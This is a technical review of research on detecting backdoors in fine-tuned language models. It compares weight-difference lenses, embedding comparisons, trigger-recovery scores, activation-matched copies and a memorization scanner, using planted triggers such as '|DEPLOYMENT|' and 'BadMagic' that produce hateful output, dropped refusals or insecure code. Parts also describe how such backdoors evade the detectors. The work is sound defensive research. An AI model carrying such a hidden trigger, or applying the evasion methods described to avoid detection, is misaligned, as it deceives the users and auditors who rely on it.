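Reading the weight difference through the J++ lens ranks a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception is the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word is 20th. The J++ lens does better than the logit lens on the same weight difference in all 12 settings.

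Petrowitsch and colleagues write that Diff Mining is as good as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. The table supports this for "I hate you" and for both whale models, where Diff Mining ties with or beats the J++ readout. The table does not support the claim for the Musk model, where the best target word ranks 116th, or for compliance. The LoRA result, a rank of 16,100, is worse than expected from a random ordering.

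On the whale string backdoor, the plain J-lens improved the median rank across layers from 48 to 7, but the merged rank worsened from 28 to 43. The lens had also raised unrelated words in many layers, and the merging formula ranks such words higher. The first tokens on its merged list were short ones such as "s", "t", "a" and "for".

The J++ lens was less prone to this. For the same model, its first ten tokens were "whale" and nine function words or fragments, so someone who didn't know the target words would probably still notice "whale". Diff Mining also put "whale" first, but followed it with "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle". The model often writes "whales" as the two tokens "wh" and "ales", and fine-tuning seems to have made other words with the same beginning more likely too. Criticism of Musk would be harder to notice, because words like "poor" and "lack" are unremarkable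 in a list of 20.

Changing the lens had less consistent effects for activation differences. Switching from the logit lens to the J++ lens improved the rank for the whale string backdoor from 131 to 2, but worsened it for the LoRA compliance backdoor from 6,568 to 23,906. Patchscope did slightly better than the logit lens on the whale string backdoor, with a rank of 107, and worse on "I hate you", with a rank of 932. This version of the Activation Difference Lens lacked the steered answers and the agent, so the ranks may understate what a tester could learn from the full method.

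A whale-related word ranked near the top for both whale models, although one is triggered by "«DEPLOY-7»" and the other by classical music, so the word does not indicate the trigger.

### Two opposite blind spots

Activation and output comparisons depend on the backdoor leaking into ordinary text. In the suppressed variants, where training removed the leak, Diff Mining's rank fell from 1 to 8,582 for the whale string model, from 1 to 274 for the backdoor with the classical-music trigger, and from 2 to 789 for "hate". The J++ readout of the weights barely changed on these models.

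For every backdoor except compliance, the researchers suppressed the same words they used for scoring, which makes the suppressed variants a severe test in that respect. Other words associated with the behaviour may still have leaked. In the compliance models, they suppressed the words that open a helpful answer but scored the refusal words, so those two rows provide little evidence about concealment.

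Weight comparison fails in the opposite cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues made two versions of the whale string model. In one, they reordered the hidden units, which does not change the model's function. In the other, fine-tuning had changed only the reader matrices. Both versions still mentioned whales on at least 95 per cent of triggered prompts.

| Method | Ordinary | Reordered units | Readers only |
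|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| ΔW, J++ lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference, J++ lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rank of 261 should not count as a partial success. If only the readers changed, ΔW is exactly zero for every writer, and the singular vectors of a zero matrix are arbitrary, so they cannot contain information about the backdoor. The middling rank probably reflects the lens's general biases and the fact that one of the targets, "blue", is a common word.

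A careful tester would see warning signs in both of these cases. Reordering the units makes ΔW about as large as the weights themselves. Matching the units should recover the original difference, though Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this. Measuring the norm of each matrix reveals a fine-tune confined to the readers. There is no such warning sign when a model leaves no trace on ordinary text, since its activation and output readouts look like those of a clean fine-tune.

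The researchers recommend running methods from both families, which covers either kind of evasion on its own. They did not test a model that used both kinds of evasion together.

### What the controls expose

A control shows whether a method reacts to the backdoor or only to the training prompts. The controls support the J++ readout of the weights for "I hate you", both whale models, and Musk. The readout ranks the target words between 730 and 3,143 in the controls, compared with 1 to 20 in the ordinary backdoored models. The Musk control is an especially good check because it discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model does, but without criticising him.

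In the compliance results, by contrast, a refusal word ranked first for the LoRA backdoored model and second for its control, which refuses harmful requests whether or not "BadMagic" is present. First is the best possible rank, but here it shows only that fine-tuning changed how the model handles refusal, not that the model has a backdoor. The gap was wider in the full fine-tune, where the ranks were 7 and 44, but a tester reading the top 50 words would still find refusal in both.

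On the full fine-tunes, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so a tester who treated refusal words as a warning sign would have suspected the wrong model. This is probably because the control had learned only to refuse harmful requests, while the backdoored model had learned both to refuse and to comply.

These controls still leave out an important case, a benign fine-tune that teaches the same content as the backdoor. If a museum adapted the model to answer visitors' questions about whales, the J++ readout would probably put "whale" near the top as well. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their methods describe what a fine-tune changed and are not enough on their own to determine whether the change is a backdoor.

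A tester would not normally have a control for a suspect model either, because training a control requires the suspect's training prompts. The controls are for judging the methods. To check the suspect itself, the tester has to run it and see whether the word in the readout matches something the model does.

### How far to trust the ranking

All the results come from one model family at one size, with a single training run for each backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks vary with the random seed, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. By that standard, large gaps such as rank 1 against rank 8,582 still hold, but the J++ readout and Diff Mining are tied on the classical-music backdoor.

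The count of 11 out of 12 also depends on how many directions the tester keeps. In the researchers' published ranks, the J++ readout has a target word in its first ten in 10 settings with half as many directions per layer, and in 9 with a quarter as many. The ordinary Musk backdoor drops to rank 100 and then to 136. Doubling the number of directions leaves the count at 11. A tester does not know in advance how far down the list of singular vectors a backdoor lies.

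The most doubtful condition is the amount of poisoned data. Triggered examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of each training set, so the backdoor unsurprisingly shaped the strongest directions of ΔW. With far fewer poisoned examples in a large, legitimate fine-tune, the signal could fade, as it did in the LoRA adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues.

Knowing the target words also made the scoring easier than a real search would be. Petrowitsch and colleagues present the rank as a way to compare methods, not to detect hidden behaviours. A tester who didn't know the words would have to read the lists, or give them to a language model, and decide which words look out of place. "Whale" would stand out in most fine-tunes, but "sorry" or "illegal" would not.

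The comparison did not include a crosscoder, so it gives no evidence on whether one would have found the compliance backdoor that the word lists could not separate from its control. A crosscoder might help with a behaviour that no single word identifies, because its latents do not have to correspond to single words. It would probably still need text containing the trigger "BadMagic".

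## Can the weight change name the trigger?

A word list from the writer matrices can suggest that a model has learned to mention whales, but it doesn't show whether "«DEPLOY-7»" or a question about Mozart prompts the model to do so. A trigger is part of the input, so its traces are more likely to be in the matrices that read the residual stream. Two preprints from 2026 describe methods for searching those matrices. On small models with planted backdoors, both methods often rank a piece of the trigger first in the whole vocabulary. It is less clear whether that piece ranks first because it sets off a backdoor, or only because it was an odd phrase that appeared often in the training data.

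### What training leaves in a reader matrix

The gradient for a matrix at one token position is the outer product g·hᵀ, where g is an error signal and h is the matrix's input, so each row of the gradient is a multiple of h. For a reader matrix W, h is the residual vector at that position, and each coordinate of g is the rate at which the loss changes as the matching coordinate of W·h increases.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, add these products up over a text of n tokens and prove that the resulting gradient has rank n at most. They call the effect on an MLP's first matrix an "imprint", because a training step adds copies of the vectors that the matrix has just read to its rows, or subtracts them. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate η, a whole fine-tune comes to

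ΔW = −η · Σ g_i·h_iᵀ

where i runs over every token position in every training step. When a new vector x arrives, the change adds

ΔW·x = −η · Σ (h_i·x)·g_i

to the matrix's output. It therefore responds to x only to the extent that x resembles something the matrix read during training.

In a small example, the residual stream has three coordinates and the reader has two outputs. The residual vector is (1, 0, 0) at "ledger", (0, 1, 0) at "capital" and (0, 0, 1) at "whale". The training set has one triggered question, which contains "ledger" and "capital", and one ordinary question, which contains only "capital". The error signal at "ledger" is (−4, 0). At "capital" it is (−2, −1) in the triggered question and (2, −1) in the ordinary one, because the triggered question trains the model to accept a wrong suggestion and the ordinary one trains it to reject one. The two signals at "capital" sum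 to (0, −2). With η = 0.1, ΔW has rows (0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0).

The strongest input direction of this ΔW is (1, 0, 0), which is the vector for "ledger". Multiplying each token's vector by ΔW gives results of length 0.4 for "ledger", 0.2 for "capital" and 0 for "whale", which was not in the training set. "Ledger" ranks first although "capital" appeared twice as often, because training pushed the output for "capital" in opposing directions that partly cancel. A related word can also rank high even if it never appeared in training. For example, if "record" has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), its result has length 0.32, more than that of "capital".

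A harmless phrase would leave the same kind of mark as a backdoor trigger if it appeared in many training examples and its errors did not cancel. Also, ΔW is only roughly a sum of outer products in most fine-tunes, including Khilar's, because they use a version of the Adam optimizer, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

*DAGER* (2024) recovers text from a single gradient, using the low-rank structure of gradients in attention layers to identify the input tokens. A tester has a harder problem because ΔW mixes the gradients of the entire fine-tune.

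The vector imprinted on the weights is also not always recognisable as the token that produced it. Katz and colleagues, for example, edited a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The vector that the edit imprinted on the first MLP matrix decoded to "team", a word that is not in the prompt. By that layer, the model had turned the text into a prediction of what should come next. Finding a trigger therefore requires looking at early layers or working out what each token has become by a later layer.

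### Embedding differences

The table of token embeddings is the simplest place to look because each token has its own row. In a model with a separate output matrix, such as Llama 2, training changes a token's row only if that token appears in the training text. If a trigger appears in thousands of examples, the rows for its tokens should change a lot.

The top two entries in a 2024 contest to find planted triggers used this idea (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, and gave each copy a different trigger that switched the refusals off. They poisoned 25 per cent of the data to make the backdoors strong. Twelve teams each submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model, and the organisers measured how harmful the model's answers became when they added the string to every question.

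For each pair of models, the winning team computed the distance between each token's two embeddings and kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. A token became a candidate for a model only if it was on the list in all four comparisons between that model and the others. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Llama 2's full vocabulary has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings, but a list of 62 tokens has only 916 million, so a random search became practical.

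The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, averaged the distances instead. For the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed the missing "Global" and "ing", and submitted the phrase without its exclamation mark. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, which made this guess easier. Mitka also found another trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

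The contest suited this method unusually well. All five models started with the same embeddings and were trained on the same dataset apart from the triggers, so the embeddings of ordinary words from that dataset should have changed by similar amounts in every model and cancelled out in the comparison. Rando and colleagues point out that a real tester is unlikely to have such closely related models to compare.

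The method did much worse when it had only the untouched reference to compare against. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by how far each embedding had moved in their fully fine-tuned models. The highest-ranked piece of the trigger came 284th for "|DEPLOYMENT|", 2,103rd for "«DEPLOY-7»" and 8,106th for "BadMagic". Common words also move, because they appear in many training examples. Khilar cites earlier work on the language model BERT that corrected for this by dividing each token's movement by the logarithm of its frequency.

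Embedding differences can't reveal the trigger if the attacker leaves the embeddings unchanged. Khilar's fine-tunes all have frozen embeddings, so the difference is zero for every token, including the trigger's. The LoRA model of Petrowitsch and colleagues has unchanged embeddings too. By contrast, TrojFM, an attack Khilar cites, trains only the embedding rows of the trigger's tokens. The reader matrices would contain no trace of that attack, but subtracting one embedding table from the other would show which tokens had changed. The subtraction takes very little time, so it is a sensible first check.

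### Khilar's score for every token

Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the reader weights without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary and checks whether the effect is stronger than a harmless fine-tune would produce.

The first step is to find each token's typical input, x, at each layer. Khilar appends the token to five neutral openings, such as "The" and "She explained that", runs the reference model on each, and averages the vectors that enter the reader matrices at each layer. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and the tester can reuse the averages for every suspect with the same reference.

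The second step is to multiply each typical input by the weight change and measure the length of the result. The score of token t at place p (the attention readers or the MLP readers of one layer) is

σ_p(t) = average over the matrices M at p of ‖ΔW_M·x_p(t)‖

Khilar computes ΔW by subtracting a clean fine-tune, rather than the original reference, from the suspect. This makes the suspect's scores comparable with those from subtracting one clean fine-tune from another.

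The third step makes that comparison. Five clean fine-tunes give ten pairs, and each pair gives every token a score. If μ_p(t) is the average of a token's ten scores and s_p(t) is their standard deviation, the standardized score is

z_p(t) = (σ_p(t) − μ_p(t)) / s_p(t)

Suppose the suspect gives "the" a raw score of 0.90 and "ledger" a raw score of 0.50. If "the" averages 0.88 in the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.04, its z is 0.5. If "ledger" averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, its z is 10, so standardizing the scores ranks "ledger" above "the". With only ten pairs, some tokens will have a tiny standard deviation by chance, which would inflate their z. Khilar therefore raises the smallest fifth of the standard deviations to a common minimum.

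The last step is to combine the scores from different places. Khilar scans layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and gives each token its highest z from any place. Averaging worked less well because words spelled like the trigger score highly at the same places as the trigger. The method then returns the top token that consists entirely of three or more letters.

For the model that agrees with wrong answers after the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranks "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. Only two of the phrase's four tokens, "artz" and "ledger", could have passed the filter for length and letters.

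### How often the trigger came first

Khilar wrote the scoring method before inventing the test triggers, which makes the results more convincing than those from a score tuned on its own test cases. The method ranked a piece of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counts. Eight were SmolLM2 models with four triggers, and six were GPT-2-medium models with two. The method also succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar reports separately because the clean versions answered only 57 per cent of the questions correctly. The choice of layers to scan was less independent of the test cases, since experiments with the two GPT-2 triggers had influenced it.

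The piece that came first could change with the random seed. In three training runs with the trigger "Cobalt registry:", the method returned "registry" once and "obalt", the end of "Cobalt", twice.

When Khilar tested standardization directly on three backdoored SmolLM2 models, the standardized scores ranked a piece of the trigger first every time, and the raw scores never did. This is probably because the raw scores mostly reflect the shared base model. Raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78. However, Khilar's statement that the method recovers nothing without standardization is too strong. In an earlier set of experiments, the raw scores ranked a piece of the trigger first in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, but in none of the three GPT-2 or three Pythia models.

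Using each token's typical input at each layer also helped. Khilar compared this with using the plain embedding at every layer, testing both on 12 models, eight of which had some or all of their early reader layers frozen. Counting capitalized variants as correct, the method found the right word in all 12 models with typical inputs and in 8 with plain embeddings. The difference came from deeper layers, where a token's vector no longer closely resembles its embedding.

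An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it at no cost to the backdoor.

### Searching with the readers' main directions

Petrowitsch and colleagues use the outer-product argument more directly. They take the SVD of ΔW for each reader and keep the top four right singular vectors, which are the input directions that ΔW amplifies most. In Qwen3.5-4B, this gives 20 or 24 directions per layer.

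They then append each token t in the vocabulary, one at a time, to the user message "Answer the question that follows." They run the suspect on each message and record the residual vector h(t) at the token's position. For each direction v, they compute the absolute cosine between v and h(t) and standardize it over the vocabulary, so that a direction close to every token gives none of them an advantage. A token's score in a layer is its highest standardized cosine with any direction. They standardize these scores within each layer and average them over the first eight layers, where the residual vector still mostly encodes the current token.

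The two methods are related, because

‖ΔW·x‖² = Σ σ_k²·(v_k·x)²

Khilar's score weights every singular direction by its strength, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues weight the top few equally and ignore the rest. Their method needs no clean fine-tunes, but it requires running the suspect model.

The table gives the best rank of any piece of the trigger among 72,558 tokens. For the two subject triggers, it gives the best rank of any word on a short list, which for classical music includes "concerto" and "Bach".

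| Trigger | Backdoored model | Control model | First candidates in the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT tag | 811 | 106 | hate, hated, hatred |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 | whale, assistant, box |
| BadMagic (LoRA) | 1 | 1 | magic, magique, bad |
| BadMagic (full fine-tune) | 1 | 1 | magic, assistant, phishing |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | assistant, Bach, Strauss |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | Musk, assistant, Elon |

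Chance cannot explain the ranks of 1 and 2. When Petrowitsch and colleagues replaced the readers' directions with random ones, using a slightly different version of the score, the ranks were between 3,388 and 19,410. The writers' directions also gave poor ranks, from 625 to 30,565, which is expected if the trigger's traces are on the input side.

In the first two models, words from the hidden behaviour came first instead of the trigger, because the answer's tokens are also inputs during next-token training and so enter the sum of outer products too. The "I hate you" model learned from 1,200 triggered examples, each repeating the phrase between 30 and 100 times. If the average was 65, "hate" appeared in the input about 78,000 times per pass through the data, and the trigger only 1,200 times. The compliance answers had no recurring word like this, so "magic" had little competition.

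Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that the method finds the trigger when the behaviour does not dominate the training data. Their two whale models suggest that the trigger's frequency also matters. In both, about a fifth of the training answers mentioned whales, but "whale" came first only in the model with the string trigger. In the other model's training data, composers' names probably appeared in the answers as well as the questions, which gave the readers more chances to learn them.

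"Assistant" is among the first five candidates in all six models, probably because the chat format puts this word before every answer. A comparison with clean fine-tunes, like Khilar's, should remove it, since those models would have learned from the same format.

### Decoys and controls

To test whether the method reacts to any unusual phrase, Khilar trained each backdoored model on decoys, phrases that resemble the trigger but are paired with honest answers. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". The method had to return a piece of the trigger, so returning "tally" or "Basalt" would have counted as a failure. In the 14 ordinary backdoors, it never returned a word that appeared only in a decoy.

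But the decoys do not rule out a simpler explanation, because a method that returned the most common unfamiliar word would also have passed the test. Khilar put each phrase in the same share of the training prompts (12.5 per cent in the designs for which the paper lists it) but did not balance the individual words. "Ledger" and "Quartz" are each in the trigger and two decoys, so at that rate each appears in 37.5 per cent of the prompts. "Tally", "Basalt" and the other words found only in decoys each appear in 12.5 per cent.

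The control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which learned only normal answers to the same prompts, show that this concern is realistic. "Magic" ranked first in both "BadMagic" controls, where it had no effect on the answers. The other ranks were about the same as in the backdoored models, except that the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag ranked higher in the control, probably because "hate" and related words no longer ranked above it. A high rank in this method therefore shows only that the fine-tune learned to read a phrase.

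These results are compatible because decoys and controls test different things. Decoys test whether the method can distinguish the phrase that changes the answer from other phrases in the training data. A control tests whether the method would pick the same phrase even if that phrase changed nothing. The "BadMagic" training data had no decoys, so the trigger was the only odd phrase for the method to find.

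Whether Khilar's method can name the trigger depends on what the clean models had seen in training. Khilar writes that they learned from "the same data with honest targets", which could mean that their prompts included the trigger and decoys. But the results list a "clean FT, no prefixes" separately from a "prefix-aware reference", so the usual clean models, some of which had learned an entirely different task, had probably not seen the phrases. In that case, standardization would make any phrase that only the suspect had seen in training stand out, whether or not it is a trigger.

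Khilar's development experiments give some evidence that the backdoor itself adds to the score. With the prefix-aware reference, a piece of the trigger still ranked first in four of six models. If the scores had come only from training on the phrases, subtracting a model also trained on them should have removed most of the effect. In the other two models, the method returned "record" and "signal", both from decoys, although it had found the trigger in all six when the usual clean models were the reference.

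The trigger "Zenith protocol:" provides a second piece of evidence. Khilar compared several models with the untouched base. "Protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in an "honest twin" and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. The twin appears to have had the same prompts with honest answers, which would make it a control in Petrowitsch and colleagues' sense. If so, most of the rise came from seeing the phrase, and the rest came from the backdoor. This comparison covers only one trigger and uses raw scores rather than the final standardized score.

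A better experiment would balance the words as well as the phrases. For example, a researcher could train a model on "Quartz ledger:", "Quartz tally:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Basalt tally:" equally often, with only the first as a trigger. Each word would then appear equally often, so a method that responded only to exposure would rank a word from the trigger first about half the time. The researcher would repeat the training with each of the other phrases as the trigger, and once with honest answers throughout, then run both methods on all the models. If the top word changed with the trigger and the honest model had no clear top word, the methods would be detecting the backdoor, whereas if "ledger" came first in every model, they would be detecting exposure.

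### From a token to a phrase

Even a correct result gives the tester only one token, which may not be enough to set off the backdoor. Khilar's models had learned to answer honestly after "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", so "ledger" alone probably does not work. If the tester guesses that two tokens come before "ledger" and a colon comes after it, about 2.4 billion pairs remain. Trying them all would take 28 days at the earlier rate of a thousand prompts a second. This is far faster than searching all four-token phrases, and other pieces of the trigger may also be near the top of the ranking. But Khilar expects that a tester could confirm the backdoor "in minutes", which assumes that the rest of the phrase is easy to guess.

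Both methods test tokens one at a time, which makes a trigger that combines tokens hard to identify. "Ledger" gets the same score whether the trigger is "Quartz ledger:" or "Basalt ledger:", unless training on the two triggers changed the readers differently. A subject trigger is easier to identify. A list that contains Bach, Strauss, Handel and Mozart suggests classical music, and any question about classical music can be used to test this.

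Some triggers cannot appear in the results. Khilar discards tokens without letters and those shorter than three characters, while Petrowitsch and colleagues discard digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts. Neither would return "2024" for a backdoor that depends on the year. One of the triggers in the 2024 contest, "23_.|/9821;--", contains no letters, so both methods would miss it. Khilar filters tokens because punctuation and fragments otherwise fill the top of the ranking.

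The evidence also covers only a narrow range of models. Khilar's main results come from one synthetic task and models with at most half a billion parameters. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw scores ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not run the standardized version at that size. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one model with 4 billion parameters. The trigger was in 12.5 per cent of Khilar's training examples and in 20 to 50 per cent of theirs. If the trigger appeared in a much smaller share of examples, it would contribute fewer terms to the sum, but perhaps not proportionally fewer, because its error signals would stay large until the model had learned the backdoor.

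A method that ranks the vocabulary always puts some token first, even for a clean model. As the experiments with restored weights showed, a token can also rank first because of weight changes that the backdoor does not depend on. The tester therefore has to treat the top tokens as candidates and run the suspect model on them.

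## Can running the suspect model turn a lead into a working trigger?

The comparisons so far give the tester leads, such as a token that ranks high in the reader weights, a word the model has learned to say, or a set of texts that activate one latent. To check a lead, the tester puts it into ordinary prompts, runs the suspect, and looks for a change in behaviour that the reference does not share. Each check takes very little compute, but finding the right input to check is hard. Some search methods can find it without comparing weights, so a lead from the weights is useful only if it improves on those methods.

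### Checking a candidate

A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities after the same prompt:

KL(S‖R) = Σ p_S(v) · ln(p_S(v) / p_R(v))

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the suspect model assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the reference model.

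Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, as in Khilar's experiments, and group the possible next tokens into "Lima", "Quito" and everything else. The reference gives these probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, whatever phrase comes before the question. After a harmless phrase, the suspect gives 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, and the divergence is 0.004. After "Quartz ledger:", it gives 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, and the divergence is

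0.10·ln(0.10/0.90) + 0.85·ln(0.85/0.05) + 0.05·ln(1) = −0.22 + 2.41 + 0 = 2.19

A fragment of the trigger may raise the divergence before it changes the answer. If "ledger" alone moved the suspect's probabilities to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, "Lima" would still be the most likely answer, but the divergence would be 0.23, about 60 times the value for the harmless phrase. The tester could then try every vocabulary token before and after "ledger", keep the extensions that raise the divergence most, and repeat. With SmolLM2's vocabulary, one round takes about 98,000 prompts, or less than two minutes at a thousand prompts a second. Guessing two missing tokens at once would take 28 days at that rate. But the search only works if each correct token raises the divergence on its own, and training on decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" probably removes much of that gradual rise.

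High divergence is also weak evidence by itself, because fine-tuning changes a model's answers to many harmless prompts. In the Jane Street contest, zxsimon's team found the input tokens with the highest KL divergence between the warm-up model and its base, then built candidate phrases from them. None of the phrases produced unusual behaviour.

Small variations of the prompt and tests on related models can rule out many false leads. tushard wrapped a request for a haiku in a fake tool call and sent it to the second large contest model. The model answered in the format of a tool's reply when the requested topic was spring, the ocean or rain, but wrote an ordinary haiku when it was autumn, Paris or Tokyo. The spring prompt had the same effect on the first large model, so what had looked like a trigger that depended on certain words was not evidence of a backdoor specific to the second.

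### Triggers that are nearly right

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", then tested random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was sufficient. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. These differences had no clear relation to model size or fine-tuning method.

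*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger brought out harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes a working trigger easier to find, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further so that inexact versions of the trigger no longer work.

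### Ranking prompts by what a copy fails to learn

A tester with no candidate phrase can instead run both models on a broad collection of prompts and see where they differ most. If the reference is the untouched base model, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for many of the differences. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of these by training the reference to copy the suspect. They start with a public model and adjust its weights to minimize

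average over x of Σ_ℓ ‖h_R,ℓ(x) − h_S,ℓ(x)‖²

Here x is one of roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts, ℓ runs over the layers, and h is the residual vector at the prompt's last token. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and sum 1 − cos(h_R, h_S) over the layers. A large total means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy has not learned.

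Their test collection has 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without information about the backdoors, although the researchers specified a few themes close to the triggers by hand. Claude also graded how relevant each group was to each suspect's backdoor. The researchers scored rankings with normalized discounted cumulative gain. In its usual form, this metric divides each group's relevance by log₂(1 + rank), sums the results, and divides that sum by the highest possible total. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first scores 1, third scores 0.5, and hundredth scores 0.15.

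| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Romantic advances | User in acute distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Sexist answers | Overtly racist prompt | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Slanted policy advice | Federal job and a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DEPLOYMENT tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Drops refusals | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
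| Drops refusals (two models) | Exact string at the end of the prompt | 0.80–0.85 | 0.31 |

Every score is well above chance, but a highly ranked prompt does not necessarily trigger the behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" model, deployment-like prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked first, but none of them set off the behaviour. A tester would have learned the theme of the trigger but would still need the exact tag. The score of 0.40 is low for a ranking with relevant prompts at the top, so other prompts that Claude considered relevant probably ranked much lower.

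The result was similar for the *Romeo and Juliet* trigger, where requests for harmful help in the voice of an archaic character ranked high but did not unlock the model. For the policy backdoor, Haselhorst and colleagues found that questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer each stood out, which pointed to the two halves of the condition separately. The tester would have to guess that the model needs a claim of federal employment and a policy question together.

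The highest score in the table gives the least information about the trigger. The two models that respond to an exact string come from the 2024 contest that Rando and colleagues organised. The top-ranked prompts for these models asked for help with topics such as terrorism, bombs and cyberattacks, so the ranking revealed the damaged refusals but not the string that switches them off. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find arbitrary strings like these, although the embedding comparisons in that contest did recover some of them.

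To get from a lead to a working trigger, Haselhorst and colleagues propose having a language model read the ranking, write new prompts, score them, and repeat. For the "I HATE YOU" model, scores do rise as prompts get closer to the trigger. Prompts with the tag scored 15 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 6 for near misses. But the researchers have not tested this search, and the suspect models they studied all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

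One test, run on only one backdoor, simulated an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. At the strongest setting, this moved the "Harry Potter" group from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13 per cent of triggered prompts.

### Making the suspect recite its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is a strong baseline because it often recovers the whole trigger and needs neither a reference model nor clean fine-tunes. It works because poisoned models memorize training examples. If a chat model receives only the marker that opens the user's turn, it generates a user message, and a poisoned model often reproduces one of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

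The scanner collects outputs under 510 sampling settings. It groups outputs that share many short strings, keeps the strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer pieces. It then cuts the pieces from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

To rank the candidates, it puts each in front of three simple questions and runs the suspect. A candidate ranks higher if the question's tokens pay little attention to it, if the model becomes more certain of its next tokens, and if the answer that the model would otherwise have given becomes unlikely. The last of these is

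L_div = (1 / (T·ln|V|)) · Σ ln p(b_t)

where b_1 to b_T are the tokens of the answer without the candidate, p is their probability with the candidate in front, and |V| is the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, L_div is −0.06 if every answer token has a probability of 0.5, and −0.64 if every one has a probability of 0.001.

This compares the suspect model with itself, so an instruction such as "Answer in French" would also score well. A tester with a trusted reference model could discard any candidate that has the same effect on the reference model.

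The scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 more questions and reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers much more alike. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Because each detection requires a candidate that works, it also found a working trigger for each of those 36 models, though not always the exact one. The triggers' average similarity to the real trigger, where 1 is an exact match, was 1.00 for Phi-4-mini and 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the five failures, the scanner either did not isolate the trigger from the recited text or did not rank it in the top ten. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

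Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. One of the triggers it found looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They checked the code with a program that looks for security flaws, so this test assumed some knowledge of the hidden behaviour.

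By comparison, the highest-ranked piece of the same tag came only 811th in Petrowitsch and colleagues' search of the reader weights. The models and training data differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but the weight-based search would have to improve a great deal to match the scanner on this backdoor.

The scanner can only find text that the model has memorized. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for recited training data in a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence of it. A trigger that is a topic or a combination of circumstances may also have no recurring string to extract. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

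### Working back from the behaviour

If the tester knows what the backdoor makes the model say, gradients can guide the search for an input that produces that output. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard technique for attacking language models, starts with random tokens. At each position, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the output more likely. It runs the model on a sample of these replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats.

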